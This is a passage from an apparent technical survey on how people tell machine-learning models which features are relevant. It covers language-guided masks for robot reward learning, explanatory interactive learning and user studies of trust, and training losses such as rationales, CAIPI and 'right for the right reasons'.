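The instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid. Before masking, Masked IRL therefore has another language model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. (*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* used a similar contrast to find missing features.) Suppose both paths pass 60 centimetres from the person, but the shortest path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and the demonstration passes 35. The teacher kept extra distance only from the laptop, so GPT-5 rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If the detour avoids two objects, GPT-5 may return two instructions, and the reward model trains on both.

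The researchers tested this on six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The vague instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The correct instruction was among the language model's suggestions 76.4% of the time. Precision is the share of marked dimensions that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant dimensions that are marked. The masks changed as follows.

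| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When the instruction was vague, the language model marked too many dimensions as relevant, and clarifying the instruction removed many of the extra ones. Recall fell slightly, although the paper's caption states that every measure improved. If a clarification names the wrong object, a mask that was too broad can become one that leaves out what matters. On new preferences, the full method picked the better path 21.4% more often than a model with vague instructions and no masks. For this test, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

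The comparison with a shortest path assumes that detours are deliberate. A person who swings wide of the laptop because the arm is awkward to move produces the same evidence as one who is protecting the laptop. One detour can also have several explanations. A path that rises over a laptop also moves away from the table, and the researchers wrote a rule into the prompt that attributes this detour to the table. Such ambiguity would be more common with more than one feature at stake, and the researchers left those cases out because the vague instructions would have sounded unnatural.

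The same contrast can support broader guesses. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) has a language model infer the purpose behind a demonstration and then judge which new objects are relevant to it. If someone packs a paintbrush and the inferred purpose is "pack art supplies", modelling clay is relevant, although it looks nothing like a paintbrush. But the paintbrush fits "set aside painting supplies" equally well, which would make the clay irrelevant.

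### Corrections that build up

Masked IRL treats whatever an instruction leaves out as irrelevant. That makes less sense when a person is correcting a robot that already does most things well. Someone who tells a car to slow down near schools has probably accepted its position in the lane. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee et al., 2025) therefore uses the mask to set how freely each weight can change. A person nudges the steering wheel and speaks, and a language model marks the features the remark is about. Marked features get a wide prior around their current weights, and unmarked features get a very narrow one. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, a nudge that would raise a marked weight by 1 raises an unmarked one by only 0.01, so the unmarked weight stays near its old value instead of shrinking to zero.

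Both methods need a fixed list of inputs. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits the list after every spoken or typed correction. A language model can add a missing feature, generalise one that is too narrow, or mask one that no longer matters. It also writes the code that computes each feature. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

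In one test sequence, a user first sees only a bowl and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for the bowl. When a laptop appears, the user says "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds a feature for that too. When going near the bowl starts to bring the arm towards the laptop, the user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX masks its feature. With a phone lying against the laptop, the robot avoids both and the user is satisfied. But the robot is still tracking only the laptop, so once the laptop is gone, it carries coffee over the phone. The user says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX generalises the laptop feature to all electronics.

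The researchers scored behaviour from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. In seven simple grid scenarios that needed different combinations of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that listed everything and then masked scored between 0.43 and 1.00. In separate tests, the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm to behaviour in scenes this simple.

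Twelve people then typed their own corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX as understanding their intentions better than either alternative (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031). As in the other robot studies, the researchers had set the preferences beforehand and chosen sensible ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX also uses language only to choose features, so it does not account for how strongly someone feels, even when an instruction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" calls for a larger weight.

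### The language model as a stand-in

The language model mostly translates a complete instruction into a mask, but it supplies the priorities itself when the instruction is vague or must be applied to new objects. The quality of the mask then depends on how closely those priorities match the person's. Several studies compare such judgements with people's, though none uses relevance masks for robots.

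Language models tend to include too many features. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists made yes-or-no judgements about 723 candidate features from another model. The psychologists accepted 138 and the language model 286, with 103 in common. The language model therefore accepted three quarters of the psychologists' features, but nearly two thirds of its selections were ones they had not accepted. Including too many features is the safer error for a mask, because it removes protection against a spurious feature without hiding a relevant one.

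Sometimes people disagree too much to provide a standard. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 18 experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.53 on average. The experts' correlations with one another averaged 0.37, ranging from 0.60 for meeting transcripts down to 0.16 for astrophysics papers. By this measure, GPT-4o could substitute for an expert as well as another expert could, but that doesn't mean it would follow a particular person's priorities. The models' stated priorities also matched their behaviour poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.56 between what a model rated as important and what it kept in its own short summaries.

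The gap between averages and individuals is clearest in conjoint experiments, where people choose between options with randomly varied attributes so that researchers can estimate how much each attribute affects the choice. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint experiments on subjects such as immigration and housing, giving five language models each original participant's demographic details and the same options. Overall, every model chose each attribute about as often as people had. The models also usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but the size was often wrong by more than five percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. None passed the test of predicting individual participants' choices. Their true performance may be worse, since they could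 have seen the published results in training, but the researchers deliberately avoided the most advanced models.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when people and language models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Models mostly agreed with the majority of people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits. When age and drinking favored different patients, people tended to put age first, while many models put drinking first. Minority answers made up 17.3% of people's responses but only 0.2% to 6.2% of the models'. Showing a model a few of one person's decisions didn't recover that person's preferences. Training four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people raised their accuracy on further decisions, in the best case from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did equally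 well.

A relevance mask requires less than these experiments do, because it needs only a yes or no for each feature. Language models are best at broad questions like this. They are least reliable for people whose answer differs from the usual one.

### Unusual priorities

Stating an unusual priority may not be enough to make a model follow it. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten fairly small vision-language models, of a kind used in robotics, pictures of household situations and a list of possible actions. By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched the action they would have chosen anyway, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Even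 when a model could identify which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction less than a third of the time. Training on examples raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, so training can correct this weakness, at least for stated priorities.

Masked IRL avoids part of this problem because its masks have no direction. A person who wants the coffee close to the laptop gets the same mask as everyone else, and the demonstrations show which direction that person prefers. A feature is harder to handle when most people would consider it irrelevant and the person doesn't mention it. Suppose someone says "stay away from the laptop" but also always steers the mug clear of a notebook, for private reasons. If the notebook's position is among the inputs, the language model will probably give it a 0. The penalty then trains the reward model to ignore a regular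 pattern in the demonstrations, and only a large number of demonstrations could outweigh the penalty.

Generalising can go wrong for the same reason. A person may want coffee kept away from a borrowed laptop and not care about their own old phone, but "electronics" covers both. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense "breaks down" for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The person can correct the list later if they notice the problem, but they may easily miss it when the phone is beside the laptop, because the system can still behave correctly. Hwang and colleagues suggest having people help refine the masks, which would require showing them what the system treats as relevant.

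## Letting people correct a model's explanations

Explanatory interactive learning lets people see and correct what a model treats as relevant. A program picks an item, shows the model's prediction and explains it, usually with an attribution. The person corrects the label, the explanation or both. The program then updates the model and picks another item. The method adds explanations to active learning, in which the person ordinarily sees only the item and, as Teso and colleagues point out, cannot tell what the model has learned or what effect their answers have had.

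### Right, wrong, and right for the wrong reasons

The most useful reply depends on whether the prediction is correct and whether the reasons behind it are correct. Here are the three cases for a classifier that sorts wolves from huskies.

| Case | Photograph | Prediction | Highlighted region | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Wolf on snow | Wolf | The animal | Confirm |
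| Wrong | Husky on snow | Wolf | The snow | Change the label to "husky" and mark the snow as irrelevant |
| Right for the wrong reasons | Wolf on snow | Wolf | The snow | Keep the label and mark the snow as irrelevant |

When a model is right for the wrong reasons, the label adds almost nothing because the model already predicts it, so the new information comes from correcting the explanation. When the prediction is wrong, the label alone may be enough. For example, a photo of a husky on snow, labeled "husky", is a counterexample to identifying wolves by the snow behind them. If the model highlights the animal but still calls a husky a wolf, marking regions can't fix the mistake, and the person has to supply the label.

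Picking the items that the model is least sure about can hide cases where it is right for the wrong reasons. A classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves may be very confident about every wolf on snow, so people would seldom see those photographs. One alternative is to let the person choose what to inspect.

### What a correction costs and what it can reach

Few datasets come with notes on which pixels or words matter, because writing them takes so much work. Suppose someone reviews 20 emails of 100 words each. Judging every word would take 2,000 decisions. If the program highlights the three words in each email that most influence the model, the person has only 60 highlighted words to check and needs to respond only to those that look wrong. They can skip the other words because a misleading word does no harm while the model doesn't use it.

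However, people can correct only the faults that the explanation shows. If a spurious word is the fourth most influential in an email, a three-word explanation leaves it out. The word may appear in a later round, after the person has removed one of the words above it. But if a model relies slightly on each of 50 spurious words, none may ever reach the top three.

An explanation of one prediction also reveals little about how the model treats very different inputs. Teso and colleagues describe FIND, a system that addresses this problem for text. It uses the whole training set to build a word cloud for each internal feature the model has learned, and lets people switch off the features that shouldn't count.

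Even a fault visible in an explanation can be hard to identify. In another of Teso and colleagues' examples, an attribution highlights a red sports car. The model might be relying on the presence of a car, the type of car, or its colour. Marking the region as irrelevant would reject all three, so someone who objects only to the colour can't express that by marking pixels.

### EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, presented EluciDebug, the first full system of this kind. It lets people without training in machine learning customise a classifier that sorts their email. The classifier uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. With one folder for hockey and one for baseball, the odds that a message belongs in the hockey folder are

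odds = (share of hockey messages / share of baseball messages) × the product over words of P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball).

EluciDebug's explanations show both parts of this calculation: how many messages each folder already holds, and which words in the message affected the decision and by how much.

Suppose there are six hockey messages for every four baseball messages, so the starting odds are 1.5 in favor of hockey. A new message about baseball contains "pitcher", which is four times as common in baseball messages, and "Chicago", which is eight times as common in the hockey messages seen so far. If the other words are neutral, the odds are 1.5 × 1/4 × 8 = 3, so the classifier gives hockey a probability of 0.75. The explanation shows that "Chicago" caused the error. If the user makes that word neutral, the odds fall to 0.375 and the probability to 0.27, and the message goes to the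 right folder. Correcting only the label would weaken "Chicago" a little, but it would also change the counts for every other word in the message.

Users can raise or lower a word's importance for either folder, and can add words that the classifier doesn't use. This partly removes the limit on what they can correct, because they don't have to wait for a word to appear in an explanation. They also choose which messages to correct, and they stop when they are happy with the results.

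The design follows principles that Kulesza and colleagues drew up earlier. Explanations should be faithful to the model and as complete as possible, but not overwhelming. Corrections should be easy to undo and always take effect, and users should be able to see what they changed. Some of these principles conflict. A complete explanation of a naive Bayes decision would list every word in the message, which is more than most people want to read.

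Kulesza and colleagues report that people in the user study who used EluciDebug understood the learning system 52% better than people who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The second figure is a maximum, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. The model changed in response to participants' corrections. But the traditional system had neither explanations nor controls over words, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

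### Explanations without a means of feedback

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback separately in two later experiments. Both used the same kind of task, with a naive Bayes classifier sorting emails about hockey and baseball. Each experiment had 180 participants, who were asked to imagine sorting a boss's inbox and reviewed 20 emails with the classifier's predictions. Half also saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants could give no feedback, a third could correct or confirm the labels, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use.

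This is the share of participants in each group who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the classifier in the first experiment. The classifier had learned from only 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate.

| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it (p < 0.001 for each). Trust and willingness to use the model fell with explanations and rose with feedback. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were therefore the most frustrated, as Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected. They thought people would be annoyed at seeing faults they couldn't fix. The data don't support that reason very well, because explanations added to frustration whether or not people could give feedback, and participants' comments mostly blamed the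 model's poor quality.

Some of that annoyance was reasonable. Among people who saw explanations of this weak classifier, 81% commented that it wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw only its predictions. In the second experiment, the classifier had learned from 200 emails and was 94.4% accurate, and 80% of those who saw explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Explanations helped people tell a good model from a bad one, but they may have made the weak classifier look worse than it was, because some of the highlighted words were evidence against its prediction.

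With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to name words trusted the classifier less than those who gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people don't like giving detailed advice without knowing why the model needs it.

In both experiments, the researchers told people that the classifier would learn from their feedback after all 20 emails, but applied the feedback only once the study was over. For the weak classifier, corrected labels raised average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and the words people named raised it to 86.2%. For the better one, the gains were 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. Whether people had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points in both experiments. This suggests that much of EluciDebug's advantage could have come from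 its controls over words. The task was easy, though, and most people already know which words go with hockey. Explanations may improve feedback more when the faults are harder to guess, as with the gel under the sugar beet leaves.

### When people follow the model

In most of these systems, the person sees the model's answer before giving their own, which may influence them. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary active learning with two other versions, one that showed annotators the model's prediction and one that also explained it. Explanations helped annotators judge how far to trust the model and led them to give richer feedback, but also anchored them on the model's judgement and added to their mental workload. These effects varied with people's knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

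Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments provide slight evidence of the same influence. When people saw the weak classifier's top three words highlighted, 28% of the words they named were among those three, compared with 21% when they didn't see the highlights. With the better classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. Some people may have copied the highlighted words, and others may have recognised good words they would have overlooked. Copied words give the model no new information, and treating them as independent evidence leads to the same double counting as when people left sliders near the model's estimates.

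Anchoring matters most when the model is right for the wrong reasons, because the person then has to reject an explanation that seems to have led to the correct label. People can resist anchoring: in the husky study, far fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing its explanations. But those students had some training in machine learning, and the classifier's reliance on snow was easy to notice.

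### Whether the order of errors matters

A model's errors may also influence people differently depending on when they appear. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early impressions count for more than later ones. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system perform well at first relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. If the same effect occurred in explanatory interactive learning, the quality of people's corrections would depend on which items the program showed first. But the participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

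In a 2020 study, Honeycutt and colleagues let people correct a model and found no order effect on trust from one session to the next. However, they measured only what people reported about the system, and people's reports are often a poor guide to what they do.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested both possibilities with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, and a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, either exactly on the face, overlapping it by a quarter, or missing it completely.

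In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the model's box was in the right place in 60% of them. The three groups differed only in when the errors came. The researchers scored each reply by how much the participant's final box overlapped the face, where 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how much the final box overlapped the model's box, to gauge how far people followed the model.

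| When errors came | Model's accuracy, first half then second half | Overlap with the face | Overlap with misplaced boxes, difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 40%, then 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Evenly spread | 60%, then 60% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Mostly late | 80%, then 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. But when the face was hard to find, people who saw most of the errors early agreed with misplaced boxes less than either of the other groups did (p = 0.027 and p < 0.001), which Pesenti and colleagues interpret as a small primacy effect.

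The difference of 0.05 is more substantial than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of that scale isn't relevant here. Someone who moved every misplaced box exactly onto the face would still score 0.125, because half of those boxes already overlapped the face by a quarter. Agreement exceeded that baseline by about 0.12 when errors came late and 0.07 when they came early. Participants seemed unaware of the effect, since all three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness at about 3.1 out of 7.

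The second experiment, with 354 other people, tested for effects between sessions. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while it supposedly learned from users' corrections. The second session was the same for everyone, with the box in the right place 60% of the time. All three groups now placed their boxes equally well (0.78) and agreed with the model to about the same extent (0.61 to 0.63). On misplaced boxes, the groups' accuracy differed by at most 0.02, which the researchers say may be noise. They suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

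Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning. The experiments were large enough to support that conclusion for tasks like this one, and a program can reduce any effect within a session by showing items in random order. But anyone can find a face, while an expert who corrects a classifier of diseased leaves has to decide which parts of the leaf should affect the classification. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, note that a box around a face is more a part of the model's answer than an explanation of it. Moving the box corrects the face's location but not the model's reasons for deciding that there was a face. People who are unsure what the right reasons are may depend more on first impressions.

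### Trust and perceived accuracy

The 2020 study found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers reasoned that correcting an error takes time and attention, which makes the error easier to remember.

The 2026 paper extends that study. In its first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time throughout. Some only said whether each result was correct, and others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. Half of each group was told the system would update between rounds and waited 45 seconds for the supposed update, but the system never changed.

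Believing in the updates had no significant effect. People who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only judged the results did (p < 0.05). But the difference in estimated accuracy just missed significance (p = 0.050), and trust did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract still says that feedback lowered both estimated accuracy and trust. The 2020 study supports that statement better than this experiment, which is not independent of it because the researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups.

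They then tried a task with more room for opinion. A real classifier predicted whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and showed the five words that contributed most to each prediction. To give people something to fix, the researchers altered the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third did both and also chose a better list of words. The researchers told the two groups that gave feedback that the classifier was learning from them, but it stayed fixed at 80% accuracy.

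Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among the 144 online workers in one experiment or the 94 students in another. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these results differ from those for the face detector because the task was more subjective. Drawing a box around a missed face corrects an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking.

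That is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers never varied subjectivity within one experiment, and the text task differed from the face task in other ways, including how much the system explained. The result was significant in one experiment and not in the other, but this doesn't show that the effects differ, and the researchers didn't compare them directly. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results fit the idea only in part. In their experiment with the weak classifier, some participants gave feedback by naming words, which leaves room for opinion. They trusted the model more than participants who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate.

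People also misjudged whether the systems were improving. Their estimates of the face detector's accuracy fell between the first and last rounds, while their estimates of the text classifier's accuracy rose, even among people who had given no feedback and had no reason to expect a change. The rise appeared again when the researchers varied the order of the passages, so a favorable order can't explain it. Similarly, 53% of the people who gave no feedback on Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak classifier predicted that it would later correctly classify an email it had misclassified.

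This is a problem for any system that, like EluciDebug, lets users stop when they are satisfied. In the text experiments, users could have become more satisfied with a model that had learned nothing from them. Testing the model on emails that the user has labelled but the model hasn't trained on would show whether the corrections had worked.

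## Training a model to follow feature priorities

Once someone has marked the snow as irrelevant, a program still has to change the classifier so that it stops using snow. The program can add training examples in which snow no longer predicts the label, penalise the classifier for responding to snow, or switch off the part that detects it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many correction techniques depend on knowing the misleading feature in advance.

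### Highlighted phrases and contrast examples

In one early method, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, 2007) asked annotators to mark the evidence a model should use by highlighting the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. They called each highlighted phrase a rationale, a term that now also covers written reasons.

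For each rationale, the program makes a contrast example by deleting that phrase from the review. The classifier should then be less confident about the label, because some of the evidence is missing. Write y for the label (+1 or −1), w for the weights, x for the original review and v for the contrast example. The classifier, a support vector machine, normally looks for weights that give y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every review, where w·x is the weighted sum of its words. The rationale adds the condition

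y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ,

where μ sets how far the score has to fall. Training can break either condition at a cost, so a few careless highlights do little harm.

The difference w·x − w·v is the total contribution of the words that no longer appear in the review once the phrase is removed. If the annotator highlighted "the romance was enchanting", then "romance" and "enchanting" must together contribute at least μ towards a positive classification. Words such as "the" don't affect the difference, because they still occur elsewhere in the review and the classifier uses only whether a word is present.

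One of the researchers highlighted rationales in 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 per review. With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the training reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. The unhighlighted text was also useful. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed, and both did worse than one trained on the full reviews. Contrast examples keep the unhighlighted text, which a strict relevance mask would delete.

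In a timing study, three of the four annotators took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to give a label and highlight rationales as to give a label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. Annotators could instead spend that time labeling more reviews. Training on 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for 1,600 reviews without them. If rationales double the time per review, the two options take the same time and the rationales give slightly higher accuracy. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% accuracy in about three quarters of the time. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, labeling more reviews would probably have been better.

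These test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gains show faster learning but not resistance to spurious features. Rationales can also be ambiguous. Two annotators marked parts of the same sentence, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", as support for opposite verdicts.

Deleting the evidence is harder in images. The crossing in the middle of a handwritten 8 distinguishes it from a 0, but painting over the crossing in black or white creates new shapes that the classifier may respond to. The approach in *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) needs no contrast examples. It models how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose what to highlight, so the highlights become evidence about the weights.

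### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

A classifier can satisfy every contrast condition and still use a spurious word. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) addresses this with CAIPI, one of the first systems to use the correction loop from the previous section with any type of classifier. When a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the highlighted parts that shouldn't count. For each marked part, CAIPI adds several copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept the same.

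If the wolf table included a copy of the wolf without snow, with the same label and target score, only the rule that uses shape alone would still fit the table, as happened with the husky on snow. CAIPI is similar to swapping the unmentioned features of two mushrooms, but it needs only one example at a time.

The program can fill the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative, or values from other training examples of the same class. The last option would fail for the wolves because every other wolf in the training set also stands on snow, so the copies would still have snow.

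Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on 70,000 images of clothing in ten categories. They put a small grey patch in a random corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the category in the training images but was random in the test images. Schramowski and colleagues report that a network trained without corrections scored 48% on the test images. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomised patch raised this to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%. These results assume perfect corrections, because a simulated user marked the patch correctly every time.

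The same corrections can have very different effects on different learners. In another test, two rules about pixel colours always agreed in the training images, and the simulated user's corrections supported one of them. The corrections barely affected a support vector machine that spreads its weights over many features and so could keep using both rules. A version that favours few nonzero weights moved clearly towards the supported rule.

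### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Making altered copies requires a sensible way to alter the marked part. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, avoid this by penalising the model's input gradients, the attribution that measures how fast the output changes with each input. Their loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

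The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if class k is correct for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The last term keeps the model's weights θᵢ small. In the middle term, which is new, Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, the reverse of the relevance masks in earlier sections. For each marked feature, the program calculates how fast the sum of the log probabilities changes with that feature's value xₙ_d, and squares the result. Examples without masks contribute nothing to this term.

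Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into the probability of one of two classes, makes the penalty easy to calculate. The model is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x)). The derivative of log p with respect to feature d is (1 − p)w_d, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p × w_d. Adding them gives (1 − 2p)w_d, so the penalty on a marked feature is

(1 − 2p)² w_d².

Suppose the weights are 1 and 2, both inputs are 1, and someone has marked the second feature as irrelevant. The score is 3, p is 0.953, and the penalty is 0.819 × 4, or about 3.28, before multiplying by λ₁. Weights of 3 and 0 would give the same prediction with no penalty. If the features always agree, as in the wolf table, both sets of weights fit the labels equally well, and only the penalty favors 3 and 0.

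Using log probabilities avoids the near-zero gradients that plain probabilities produce when a model is confident. In this example, the derivative of p itself is p(1 − p)w_d, or 0.09, and its square is only 0.008. Ross and colleagues report that the log version worked best in practice.

However, the log version can also miss a feature the model relies on, because (1 − 2p)² is zero when p is 0.5. With the same weights and feature values of 2 and −1, the score is 0 and so is the penalty. Yet the model still relies heavily on the second feature, since changing its value from −1 to 1 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. This rarely matters in logistic regression, because all examples share the same weights, which are still penalised through the more confident predictions. A neural network can rely on a feature for some examples and not others, so it could keep using a marked feature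 where its predicted probability is near 0.5.

### Setting the penalty, and what it achieved

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about the same size. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that does best on set-aside data fails here, because those data usually contain the same spurious feature and a model that uses it would score best. In their tests, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one lowered the model's accuracy to chance.

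One of their tests used handwritten digits with the same kind of grey patch as in the clothing images. The uncorrected network scored 55% when the patches were random, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought accuracy back to the level on ordinary digits. In another dataset, each example combined measurements of a flower with measurements of a tumour, and either set could predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the model with those measurements marked as irrelevant, removing them had almost no effect on accuracy.

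Not every example needs a mask. In the test with two colour rules, the network always learned the rule about the corners without masks, but switched to the other rule when the corners were marked as irrelevant. This needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some images with masks. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images, perhaps because the other rule was harder to learn.

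Ross and colleagues also suggest a method for when no one knows which features are spurious. The program trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to rely on different features. After several rounds, an expert can compare the models and choose the one with the most sensible reasons, without having to mark any images. On the digits with patches, the second model already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits.

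### Changing what the loss penalises or rewards

Other methods also use a loss on explanations but compute the attributions differently. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on images of digits and clothing with decoy patches. The table gives accuracy on test images where the patches no longer matched the label.

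| Method | Attribution | Use of the person's feedback | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| RRR (Ross and colleagues' loss) | Input gradient | Penalises wrong regions | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Penalises wrong regions | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| RBR | Influence functions | Penalises wrong regions | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Penalises wrong regions | 97.1% | 76.7% |
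| HINT | Grad-CAM | Rewards right regions | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| CAIPI's copies | LIME | Adds training examples | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| No patches in the data | – | – | 98.8% | 89.1% |

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where the network represents shapes instead of single pixels. It scores each region by how active that layer's features are there, giving more weight to features with a larger effect on the output. The map is coarse, so it may not line up exactly with a small patch. Influence functions estimate how a model would respond to small changes in its training data. They require second derivatives, which made RBR slow and hard to train. Contextual decomposition splits the output into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the part from the rest.

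HINT instead uses feedback about which regions should count. People often find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to outline all the right ones. Rewarding the right region also doesn't stop the network from using the patch, which may be why HINT did no better than an uncorrected network on clothing. But penalizing one wrong reason can lead the network to rely on another. Ranking losses are a looser alternative, requiring only that relevant features score higher than irrelevant ones, so nobody has to decide what the scores should be.

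RBR scored highest on digits by a tiny margin, and RRR scored highest on clothing. RRR needed only a few dozen masks, while CAIPI's copies needed many more. The copies also did badly when the masks covered only part of each patch, because the model could still get the answer from the rest of the patch. On clothing, their gain fell from 29.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while RRR's fell from 31.1 to 24.2. CDEP gained almost as much on digits from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so its improvement may have had little to do with the feedback.

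None of the methods improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where the known spurious feature was coloured patches stuck to the skin. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the network for using the patches, the attributions showed that it also responded to dark corners in the photographs, which nobody had marked.

All these masks apply to regions, so they can't separate a car's colour from its shape. Concept-level corrections can, if the model represents such qualities separately. A user can give an instruction like "never base the decision on the shape", and the program penalises the model's response to shape wherever the object appears. Teso and colleagues list several methods that do this, including RRC and ProtoPDebug. The penalty works much like the one on pixels, but the model must have a concept that matches what the user means.

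### Correcting the sugar beet classifier

Patches that researchers add themselves are easy to mark and have nothing to do with the task. The sugar beet classifier, which had relied on the gel under the leaves, was a more realistic test. A plant biologist decided that the background should never be a reason for a classification, so the masks covered everything except the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' loss, but applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels.

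| Background of the test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

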